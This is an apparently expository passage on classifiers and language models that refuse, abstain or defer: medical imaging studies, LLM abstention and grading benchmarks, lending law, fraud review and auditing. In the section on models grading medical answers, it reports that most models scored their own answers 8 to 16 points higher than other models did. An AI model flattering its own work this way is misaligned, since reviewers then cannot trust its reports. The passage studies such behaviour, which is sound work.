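Counting refusals as errors guards against exaggerated claims, but Stahlmann and colleagues cite research in which it substantially biased estimates of accuracy. The full table is more useful because readers can apply their own assumptions about what happens after a refusal.

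Under the main reporting standard, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), researchers should provide such a table and explain how they handled indeterminate results. They should also state whether they fixed their thresholds in advance, which would reveal a threshold chosen on the test cases. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) checked 114 studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019, before and after the journal began encouraging authors to follow STARD.

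| STARD item | Studies reporting it in 2015 | Studies reporting it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of indeterminate results | 7 of 42 (17%) | 4 of 72 (6%) |
| Table of test results against true condition | 4 of 42 (10%) | 14 of 72 (19%) |
| Thresholds for the test, and whether fixed in advance | 19 of 42 (45%) | 35 of 72 (49%) |

Reporting improved overall, but not for indeterminate results. Some of these studies may have had none, but they could have said so in one sentence. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers had no patients with indeterminate results or left them out.

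## What refusal has achieved in medicine

Several medical classifiers made fewer errors on the cases they decided when they could refuse others. Most of this evidence comes from small studies or stored records, and it rarely shows what happened to the patients whose cases were refused. The largest study of AI in working clinics found more cancers with AI than without, but did not measure the effect of refusal separately. Language models, by contrast, seldom refuse to answer medical questions, even when essential information is missing.

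### Small studies of medical images

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI* (Prince, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to tell one type of brain tumour from others that grow in the same area. Specialists recognise this tumour on scans about 86% of the time, but about nine in ten diagnoses still depend on a surgical biopsy. If the program refuses to classify a scan, the patient has a biopsy, as most patients do now, but a correct answer could spare them that operation.

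The program makes 5,000 predictions for each scan, using slightly different versions of the same network, and then applies two rules. The "average rule" picks the diagnosis with the higher average probability. The "spread rule" is based on how widely the predictions vary, because they tended to vary more for craniopharyngiomas than for other tumours. The program refuses to give a diagnosis if the rules disagree.

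Prince and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.5% with 34.2% of cases refused, but that accuracy is inconsistent with their other figures. Their methods section gives 33 test patients, while the percentages fit 35, of whom 17 had a craniopharyngioma and 18 had another tumour. The program refused 12 patients, 10 of them with other tumours, which left 15 with craniopharyngiomas and 8 with other tumours. The reported sensitivity of 93.3% means that it identified 14 of the 15 craniopharyngiomas, and the false positive rate of 12.5% means that it was wrong about one of the 8 other tumours. It therefore classified 21 of 23 patients correctly, or 91.3%. The published 95.5% equals 21 out of 22, so the calculation may have omitted one patient.

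The abstract also gives the accuracy before refusals as 80.8%, which matches a different measure of an older model. The accuracies in the results section are 68.6% for the average rule and 85.7% for the spread rule.

| | Average rule alone | Spread rule alone | Both rules must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craniopharyngiomas identified | 15 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 14 of 15 |
| Other tumours identified | 9 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 7 of 8 |
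| All right answers | 24 of 35 (68.6%) | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 21 of 23 (91.3%) |

Requiring agreement removed three of the spread rule's five errors, but it also withheld nine of its right answers. If every patient without a verdict has a biopsy, requiring agreement is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis is more than four times as bad as an avoidable biopsy.

The study is too small to support Prince and colleagues' conclusion that the program beats specialists. With 23 decided patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The false positive rate is even less certain because it rests on one error in eight patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. False positives matter most if a hospital skips the biopsy because of the program's verdict. Prince and colleagues devised the spread rule after seeing how the predictions for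 the test patients varied, so the results are probably too optimistic.

A larger study of bone density had similar results. Yildiz, Delibaş and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Controlled Multi-Vertebral Transfer Learning Ensemble for Patient-Level Three-Class Osteoporosis Screening*, used CT scans that 190 patients had undergone for other reasons. Their program classified each patient as having normal bone density, osteopenia (moderately low density) or osteoporosis, and was right about 142 of them (74.7%). When it refused to classify the 53 patients for whom its highest class probability was below 0.64, its accuracy on the other 137 rose to 79.6%.

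The program would have been right about 33 of the 53 patients it refused to classify and wrong about the other 20. Those patients could have a DXA scan, the standard test of bone density, which is much easier to justify than brain surgery. Scanning all 53 to avoid 20 errors is worthwhile if an error is more than 2.65 times as bad as an additional scan.

The program could also protect patients by flagging more of them for osteoporosis instead of refusing. Without refusals, it missed 14 of the 43 patients with osteoporosis. When Yildiz and colleagues had it flag anyone with at least a 26% probability of osteoporosis, it missed 10, but false alarms rose from 12 to 21. A clinic that mainly fears missed osteoporosis would want to compare this change with refusal before adopting either. All these results may be too favourable, because Yildiz and colleagues used the same patients to decide when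 to stop training and to measure performance.

### New diseases and other hospitals

A refusal can also point to a disease missing from the training data. *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map* (Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that separates this situation from ordinary ambiguity, and applies it to subtypes of breast cancer. The program rejects a case as novel if the highest class score is below a threshold, and as ambiguous if the two highest scores are close together.

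Refusals due to ambiguity are easiest to tell apart from refusals due to unfamiliarity if the network scores each class separately, so that the scores don't have to add up to 1. Scores of 0.90 and 0.85 for two subtypes would then indicate ambiguity, while scores of 0.10 and 0.05 would indicate an unfamiliar patient. If many refused patients are unfamiliar in the same way, they may have a subtype that nobody has described. A doctor reviewing a single patient could hardly discover that, so these refusals should also go to researchers who can look at them together.

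A program's results can also worsen when it moves to another clinic. In *DeepTag*, Nie, Zehnder and colleagues (2018) trained a program on 112,558 veterinary notes to assign 42 codes, nearly all of them for diseases. It learned to leave uncertain notes to human experts, which improved its results. The training notes came from a university hospital, and about 15% of the words in notes from a private practice never occurred in them. At the hospital, 92% of the notes that the program labelled as tumour cases were correctly labelled, compared with only 26% at the private practice. A clinic therefore can't rely on accuracy measured elsewhere when it decides how many notes its staff need to check.

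### Sharing the work with radiologists

The larger imaging studies divide cases between a program and radiologists. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019), the program classified the test X-rays for pneumonia when its confidence was high, which was in more than half of the cases, and a group of radiologists decided the rest together. The combination was more accurate than either the program or the radiologists alone.

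Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a similar division for mammograms. Their system decides the cases it is certain about and refers the rest to a radiologist. It can also check the image after the radiologist has read it, in case the radiologist missed a tumour.

CoDoC, a system proposed in 2023, uses an existing AI tool's confidence scores to combine its strengths with those of radiologists. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) discusses CoDoC and takes a similar approach to liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. The paper's AI program was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%,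 depending on the test set.

These are large savings, but the studies used stored images, and simulations can overstate the benefit because they typically assume that radiologists read a case equally well after a refusal. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did worse after a refusal, and radiologists in a clinic using these classifiers would also spend the day on mostly difficult images.

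*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The study followed the women for 39 months, so its count includes cancers found well after the screening.

| | AI | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers flagged (sensitivity) | 54.1% | 43.7% |
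| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Many of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet. Even so, referring a case to one radiologist is far from guaranteed to produce the right answer. If a program refuses to decide on the case of a woman with early cancer and the radiologist then clears her, she is no better off, although the error now counts against the radiologist instead of the program.

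British screening services normally have two people read each mammogram. The study also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, which cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers detected by 17.7%. The AI does not need to refuse any cases here, because when the two readers disagree, the case can go to someone else.

The system then ran at 12 screening sites on 9,266 new cases, without influencing anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's thresholds had to be recalibrated. If the AI had already been deciding cases with the old thresholds, it could have recalled the wrong number of women or cleared some who needed another look. A trial run like this can reveal such problems before they affect patients.

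### AI in working clinics

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, did let AI influence care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports its results for 463,094 women aged 50 to 69, screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI support for 260,739 of the women.

| | With AI | Without AI |
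|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests, per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer, per 1,000 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% |

Radiologists using AI found about one more cancer per 1,000 women than those without it, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women, though that difference could be due to chance, so the additional cancers did not come from recalling more people.

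Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI. If they used it more often for certain kinds of mammogram, the women screened with AI could have differed from those screened without it, and that could explain some of the difference in detection. A trial that assigned women at random would avoid this problem.

PRAIM also provides little evidence about refusal in particular, because it compared reading with AI to reading without it, not an AI that can refuse to one that must decide every case. Two radiologists remained involved throughout, so the results don't show what would happen if the AI cleared women on its own. They support using AI alongside radiologists, but the case for letting it decide the easy mammograms alone still rests mainly on simulations.

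Eye screening offers a compromise between these arrangements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested AI as one of two readers of photographs of the back of the eye, with another person settling disagreements. This required substantially less human reading than using two human readers, and performance was comparable in some settings. A person still reads every photograph at least once, so the savings are smaller than if the AI decided easy cases alone. But the human reader can catch mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold would let through. An error that both readers make still goes undetected. In the brain tumour study, for example, the two rules agreed on a wrong diagnosis for two patients.

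### Language models that answer anyway

A language model can refuse in words, so it seems well placed to say when a medical question lacks the information needed to answer it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two collections, one based on medical licensing exams and one on clinical reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 mini list the important facts in each question, choose the one most needed for a correct answer, and rewrite the question without it. They then gave the models being tested both versions, with and without an option to abstain.

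The table shows results on clinical reasoning questions, using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included no worked examples. The two accuracy columns are for questions without the option to abstain.

| Model | Right, full question | Right, key fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
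| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 45% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 44% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 37% | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 35% | 56% | 66% |

The two most accurate models never abstained. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, but also on more than half of the complete questions. Refusal is useful only if it depends on the case, so the change in abstention between the last two columns matters more than its level. Removing the most important fact raised abstention by less than ten percentage points in every model here.

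Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and Machcha and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference overall. One exception was Qwen3 8B, which abstained on 27% of the incomplete questions with worked examples and 8% without them, while its abstention rate on complete questions stayed at 6%. But only the examples shown with incomplete questions included some with "abstain" as the right answer, so the model may have been copying the examples rather than noticing the missing fact.

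The test's prompts discouraged abstention by telling the models that exactly one option was correct and asking them to select it, as in an exam with no penalty for guessing. GPT-4.1 still answered about two thirds of the incomplete questions correctly, so answering was a sensible strategy under those instructions. A doctor faces different consequences, and a fairer test would tell the model how wrong answers and abstentions are scored.

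The exact zeros are also somewhat suspect. GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, got only 21% of the complete questions right in the same setting, not far above chance. A model that picked at random would have abstained about one time in seven, but GPT-4.1 nano never did. Either it avoids that option even when its answers are nearly random, or the method of recording answers missed some abstentions.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets. They conclude that offering an option to abstain increases models' uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the new option can itself enter the set. For GPT-4.1 nano, the average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options, exactly one more, because the sets already contained every option. The larger sets are therefore weak evidence that a model becomes more cautious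 when it is allowed to abstain.

People also checked 49 of the incomplete questions, using answers from Qwen models, and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them.

| | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention warranted | 5 | 33 |
| Abstention not warranted | 2 | 9 |

Machcha and colleagues infer from this that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. The 33 answers clearly support the second claim. The first is less reassuring, because abstention was warranted in 78% of all the questions and 71% of those on which the model abstained, so abstaining at random would have done about as well. The results give little sign that these models could identify which questions warranted abstention, but the numbers are too small to show more than that.

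Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, using a separate benchmark on which models usually answered even when they could abstain.

### Models that grade medical answers

Models show the same reluctance when they judge answers instead of giving them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) uses 19,000 answers that five language models wrote to 3,800 German medical questions. Ten physicians and nine language models graded the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained.

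| Grader | Agreement with the physicians' majority | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.3% | 2.7% (median) | 13.7% (median) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The two models that agreed most with the physicians never abstained in 19,000 judgments. The two that agreed least abstained most often, but their abstentions were only weakly related to how hard the physicians found the question. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

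Gemini 3 Flash should not necessarily have abstained as often as the physicians. Physicians were told to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and a neurologist may have good reason to pass on a question about skin disease, but a language model has no such specialty. The agreement figures also leave out abstentions, so the physicians' 88.3% covers only the answers they were willing to grade, while Gemini's 87.8% covers every answer with a clear majority. By that comparison, the model did at least as well as a typical physician.

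Gemini's weakness is that if about one in eight of its grades is wrong, a reviewer has no abstentions to show which ones to check first. Asking a model to check its own work is a poor substitute for abstentions, because four of the five models that graded their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated models did.

### Asking for more information or deferring

A doctor who can't yet make a diagnosis often asks another question before calling a colleague. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases at King's College London, discusses models that give confident recommendations in situations for which nobody has validated them. He says a thoughtful clinician would ask for more information first, but the model would not.

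Whether to ask depends on what the answer could change. Let C be the expected cost of the best action now, q the cost of asking, and C(a) the expected cost of the best action after the answer a. Asking is worthwhile if

q + Σ P(a) · C(a) < C

where the sum runs over the possible answers and P(a) is the probability of each.

With the invented penalties used earlier (100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a referral), the program should refer a patient with a 10% risk of disease. Suppose the patient could first answer one of two questions, and 20% of such patients would answer yes to each.

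| | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Best action after "yes" | Best action after "no" | Expected cost, without q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 45% | 1.25% | refer | call healthy | 1.4 |
| Question 2 | 20% | 7.5% | refer | refer | 2 |

Question 1 is worth asking if it costs less than 0.6, because its answer lets most patients go home without a referral. Question 2 also changes the estimated risk, but it is not worth asking however low its cost, because the program would refer the patient whatever the answer.

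Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how language models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information, and deferring to a clinician. They took 50 invented patient records from a public collection and gave the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the information in each, for a total of 200 situations. A model that asked for information chose from a list of the items still hidden, received the recorded answer, and then had to give a diagnosis or defer. Yang and Wu did not tell the models how much of the record was missing.

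At least two of the three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of the cases in which it had at least three quarters of the record, while Qwen asked for more information in 80% of the cases in which it had a quarter of the record and in half of those in which it had the full record. Switching between these two models would therefore be enough to change how many of a hospital's patients reach a clinician.

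Yang and Wu then checked how good Qwen's questions were by comparing the item Qwen had chosen in each of 105 situations with one drawn at random from the same hidden information.

| After receiving | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| the item Qwen chose | 46 | 25 | 34 |
| a random item | 40 | 20 | 45 |

Qwen made 11 more diagnoses when it chose its own question than when it was given a random item, with 6 more right and 5 more wrong. Its diagnoses were no more accurate (65% right, against 67% with a random item). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they give no evidence that Qwen could pick the question that would settle a case.

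The option to ask did not clearly make Qwen safer either, compared with a separate run on the same 200 situations in which the model could only decide or abstain.

| Final result | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Share of diagnoses that were right | 77% | 72% |

With the additional options, Qwen avoided or corrected 14 of its 32 errors but made at least 12 new ones. It also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses, but correctly diagnosed 15 cases it had previously abstained on. Overall, it left 29 more cases undecided and made two fewer errors. Even if asking carried no penalty, the change would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis were more than 14.5 times as bad as leaving a case to a clinician. Under the invented medical penalties, a miss is 50 times as bad as a referral and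 a false alarm is 5 times as bad, so the result would depend on whether the net reduction was in misses or false alarms.

The small net improvement came entirely from the 50 situations with complete records, where Qwen made seven fewer errors. In the 150 with incomplete records, where a question could help, it made five more. One answer may have made it confident enough to decide without giving it enough information to be right. A model allowed to ask several questions in a row, as a doctor can, might do better, but Yang and Wu cite earlier work in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

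The records were synthetic, and nobody had determined whether deciding, asking or deferring was the best action in each situation. The study can therefore show what followed from a model's choice, but not how often the model chose well. In 25 of the 50 complete records, Qwen requested more information when there was none left to give. In a clinic that lets a model ask questions, a request like this would leave the patient waiting for an answer that nobody can supply, unless the software passed the request to a clinician after a set time.

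## What refusal does in lending, fraud detection and auditing

Many lenders use a scoring program that estimates each applicant's risk of default, accepts applicants whose risk is below one limit, declines those above another, and refers the rest to a loan officer. With the invented lending costs used earlier, the limits would be 5% and 50%.

Undetermined and contradictory verdicts would both send an application to a loan officer, who would handle them differently. Applicant 10 matched no hypothesis, so the officer needs information that isn't in her file, such as bank statements. The officer could also offer her a smaller loan, which limits the loss if she defaults and gives the lender its first record of whether a borrower like her repays. Applicant 12, the contradictory case, has a high salary but only secondary education, so the officer might check whether the salary comes from a permanent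 job.

When a lending program refuses to decide, the applicant still has no loan, whereas a patient whose case a medical program refuses usually stays under a doctor's care.

People with thin credit files, meaning little or no recorded borrowing, are the most likely to be undetermined. Under the basic JSM-method, removing attributes from a file can only reduce the number of hypotheses it meets, so a nearly empty file will usually meet none. Applicant 9, for example, would meet no hypothesis if the lender had no record of her high salary. If the lender rejects people with thin files, it never learns how they would have repaid, and the next applicants like them will be undetermined too.

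Better information can break this cycle. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) studied 611 small Malaysian firms that had applied for loans. Using only the application form, a logistic regression model gave the defaulter the riskier score in 65% of pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter. Adding six months of bank statements raised this to 81%. But the test set had only 37 defaulters. Every firm also already had either a good credit record or a history of default, so the gain may not carry over to firms with no record.

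### What the law requires when there is no decision

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed consumer application to notify the applicant of an approval, a counteroffer or an "adverse action", such as a denial. "Undecided" is not one of the options, so the deadline still applies when a program refuses to decide.

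If the applicant could supply missing information, the lender can instead send a notice that lists it and sets a reasonable deadline. This suits an undetermined verdict if the lender needs the information, but somebody still has to settle a contradictory verdict on a complete file within the 30 days.

Under Regulation B, a lender that denies credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so "our program could not classify you" presumably would not be either. If an applicant's score falls in a "gray band" and the officer who receives the referral denies the loan, the official commentary requires reasons from both the scoring system and the officer's assessment.

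This is awkward for the JSM-method. The program can at least identify applicant 12's secondary education, but every attribute scores zero for applicant 10, so the lender gets no reason to pass on to her. The regulation's sample form does list "no credit file" and "limited credit experience", which would fit many applicants with thin files but not necessarily applicant 10.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. If lenders rely on a contract or consent, they must let the applicant request human intervention, give their view and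 contest the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Involving a bank employee at the end is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

The ruling's reasoning suggests how the law would treat programs that refuse to decide, although the case did not involve one. If software turns a missing verdict into a rejection, the applicant has probably received an automated decision. If an officer examines the application afresh, the decision is probably human, and more clearly so than if the officer had a score to follow. If the officer routinely declines every undetermined applicant, the missing verdict would count as an automated decision, as SCHUFA's score did.

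In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. By contrast, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. It also allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a lender could not approve applicant 10 merely because the program had found nothing against her.

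### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender that declines a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general form of this difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it would replace.

For applicants with recorded attributes x, the default rate is

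P(default | x) = P(approved | x) · P(default | x, approved) + P(declined | x) · P(default | x, declined)

The lender's records supply every term except the last. Reject inference is the name for methods of filling it in. Three are common:

- Reweighting counts approved borrowers more heavily if they resemble the declined applicants.
- Extrapolation trains a model on the approved borrowers and treats its predictions for the declined applicants as if they were outcomes.
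- Parcelling does the same but raises the predicted default rate by a factor that the lender chooses.

The first two methods assume that approved and declined applicants with the same recorded attributes would default at the same rate. This is wrong if the officer noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a vague answer about debts. Parcelling allows for a difference, but the lender has to guess its size. The lender cannot tell from the approved loans which assumption is right, and extrapolation is least reliable for applicants unlike any past borrower.

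The missing term can decide whether refusal was worthwhile at all. Suppose a program refers 1,000 applicants to loan officers, who approve 800 and decline 200. Of the 800, 16 default. Using the earlier costs of 60 for a default, 6 for a lost good customer and 3 for a review, the lender can compare review with approving all 1,000:

| Assumed default rate among the 200 declined | Cost of approving everyone | Cost of review | Result of review |
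|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as among the approved | 1,200 | 5,136 | loses 3,936 |
| 20% | 3,360 | 4,920 | loses 1,560 |
| 40% | 5,760 | 4,680 | saves 1,080 |
| 60% | 8,160 | 4,440 | saves 3,720 |

Review pays for itself only if more than about 32% of the declined applicants would have defaulted. The lender's own records fit every row equally well.

Some declined applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency may know whether they repaid. But another lender thought those applicants worth the risk, possibly on different terms. A more reliable method is to approve a random sample of the applicants whom the officers would have declined. If the lender approves 50 of them and 20 default, the default rate for the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%, a range too wide to show whether review saves money. The experiment would cost about 1,020 more than declining all 50, which is nearly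 as much as the saving in the 40% row.

Missing outcomes also hamper programs that learn when to defer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that such programs need correct answers that don't depend on the human reviewers, and that these are often impossible to get. In lending, if the officer rejects an application, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

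### Reviewing fraud alerts with a fixed team

Fraud departments use a similar three-way system. As Kalan and colleagues describe it, a program can approve clearly legitimate transactions, block highly suspicious ones and send the rest for manual review. Reviewers can check only a limited number of cases a day, so the program has to select which ones to send them.

One way to judge that choice is to count how much fraud a given amount of review would find. *DKFraudNet* ranks users by their estimated risk and defines

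C(b) = frauds among the riskiest share b of users / all frauds

If 1,000 users include 20 fraudsters and 15 of them are among the riskiest 100, then C(10%), the share of fraudsters found in the riskiest 10% of users, is 75%. This ranking puts the most suspicious cases first, whereas Chow's rule refers the least certain ones. When nearly everyone is honest, few cases reach even a 50% probability of fraud, so the two methods can select much the same cases. Calculating C requires knowing whether each user was a fraudster, including those not selected for review, so it works only on past data in which someone verified every user.

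Public data on how fraud analysts decide are scarce, so Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, simulated 50 analysts. They used a data set of a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. They generated each analyst's answers by reversing the true answer with a probability that depended on the application's features and, for many analysts, on a program's fraud score. Some analysts relied heavily on that score, some considered only a few features, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

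In the tests, each analyst could take only a limited number of cases from each batch of 250 or 5,000 applications. The team as a whole could review 20% or 50% of a batch, and in some tests half the analysts were absent. The simplest method automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until the team reached its limit, and accepted the rest. Another method predicted how costly each analyst's mistakes would be on each case and looked for the best assignment for the whole batch.

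The loss in the table counts a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.054, so a missed fraud is nearly 19 times as bad.

| Analysts | Loss, random assignment | Loss, assignment by predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None (program decides everything) | 918 | 918 |
| Mixed team | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Analysts who mostly follow the program | 813–816 | 783–810 |
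| Analysts who use few features | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Analysts biased against older customers | 712–736 | 682–714 |

With random assignment, review by the mixed team reduced the loss by 16% to 19%. Analysts who mostly agreed with the program helped less. Assigning cases by predicted mistakes did worse than random assignment for the mixed and standard teams, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to learn from, but did better for the other three teams, perhaps because their mistakes were easier to predict.

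The biased analysts produced the lowest losses, so a bank that chose its reviewers by total loss would have picked them. When the program decided alone, one age group had about three times the false alarm rate of the other. With the biased team and random assignment, that group's rate was four to five times the other's.

The loss also leaves out the cost of review. If the test month held an eighth of the million applications, a team reviewing 20% of them would have checked about 25,000 to save the equivalent of about 160 missed frauds. That is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 1/150 of a missed fraud. Reviewing 50% of applications instead made almost no difference to the loss.

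In a second set of experiments in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues had a program raise alerts and divided only those alerts among nine simulated analysts and a second classifier. The analysts could therefore clear false alarms but not find frauds the program had missed.

The method uses a classifier to estimate the probability of fraud for each alert and another model to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about it. A solver then assigns the alerts to maximize the expected number of right answers within everyone's workload limits. In training, the method gives costly mistakes more weight. It needs only one analyst's answer for each past case, which is realistic because fraud departments seldom have several people review the same alert.

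The alert program wrongly flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. Costs are per 100 alerts, and a missed fraud again counts as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Missed fraud compared with false alarm | Decline every alert | Classifier alone | Alerts shared at random | Alerts assigned by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times as bad | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 times | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
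| 5% | 3.5 times | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 times | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 times | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 4.85 |

Assigning the alerts at random cost 13% to 19% less than leaving them all to the classifier. But the simulation included only analysts whose decisions would cost less, on average, than declining every alert, so it assumed part of the benefit of human review. Assigning alerts based on the model's estimates of who would be right usually reduced the cost further, but not in the first row, where those estimates were no better than guesses.

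The classifier also had to handle about a tenth of the alerts in every test, so the experiments show more about which analyst to ask than about when the classifier should refuse. In a real department, such a method could send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would then rise. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison between them and provide new training data.

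### Payments that go through by default

Instant payments leave little time for review. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, the Brazilian system that handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A completed transfer is final, and in 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in the fraud claims it accepted. A bank can let a payment pass, block it, or hold it for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst reviews a held payment in time, it goes through.

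An unreviewed refusal therefore lets the payment through, whereas in lending it leaves the applicant without a loan. The simulation sets the harm of wrongly blocking a payment at 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. For a payment of 1,975 reais, the average size of an accepted fraud claim, that harm is about 90 reais, while letting a fraud through would lose about 1,800. If nobody will be free to review the payment, blocking it is cheaper on average than letting it through once the probability of fraud exceeds about 5%.

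Under one fixed rule, 52% of held payments went through before an analyst could review them. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when payments arrive cut this to 2%. The fixed rule did better than one that took account of the queue, but not when the team was half the size. A bank should therefore reconsider its thresholds whenever it changes its staffing.

Simulated losses fell by about a quarter compared with no intervention when the program gave the fraud the higher score in 82% of pairs of one fraudulent and one honest payment. Refusal can account for only part of this reduction, which also includes the effect of blocking payments outright. Zeimarani and colleagues consider the simulated losses optimistic. They also note that a bank, like a lender, has a gap in its data, because it never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. A simulation can record this for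 every payment.

### Ignorance and conflict in auditing

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair and complete, and a program can help by picking out unusual entries for them to examine. One proposal for doing so uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with evidence that can separate ignorance from conflict. The theory spreads a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possible answers. For a set A, it then defines two quantities:

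- belief: bel(A) = Σ m(B), over every set B that lies inside A
- plausibility: pl(A) = Σ m(B), over every set B that overlaps A

In the credit table, there is no evidence about applicant 10, so the theory would put all the mass on "good or bad", giving "good" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Suppose applicant 12's high salary puts 0.6 on "good" and his secondary education puts 0.6 on "bad", with the remaining 0.4 in each case on "good or bad". The theory combines the two pieces of evidence by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the answers that both masses allow. No answer is both "good" and "bad", so 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 goes on the empty set, and this mass measures the conflict.

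| Mass on | Applicant 10 | Applicant 12, conflict kept | Applicant 12, conflict removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| bad | 0 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| good or bad | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| no answer (conflict) | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

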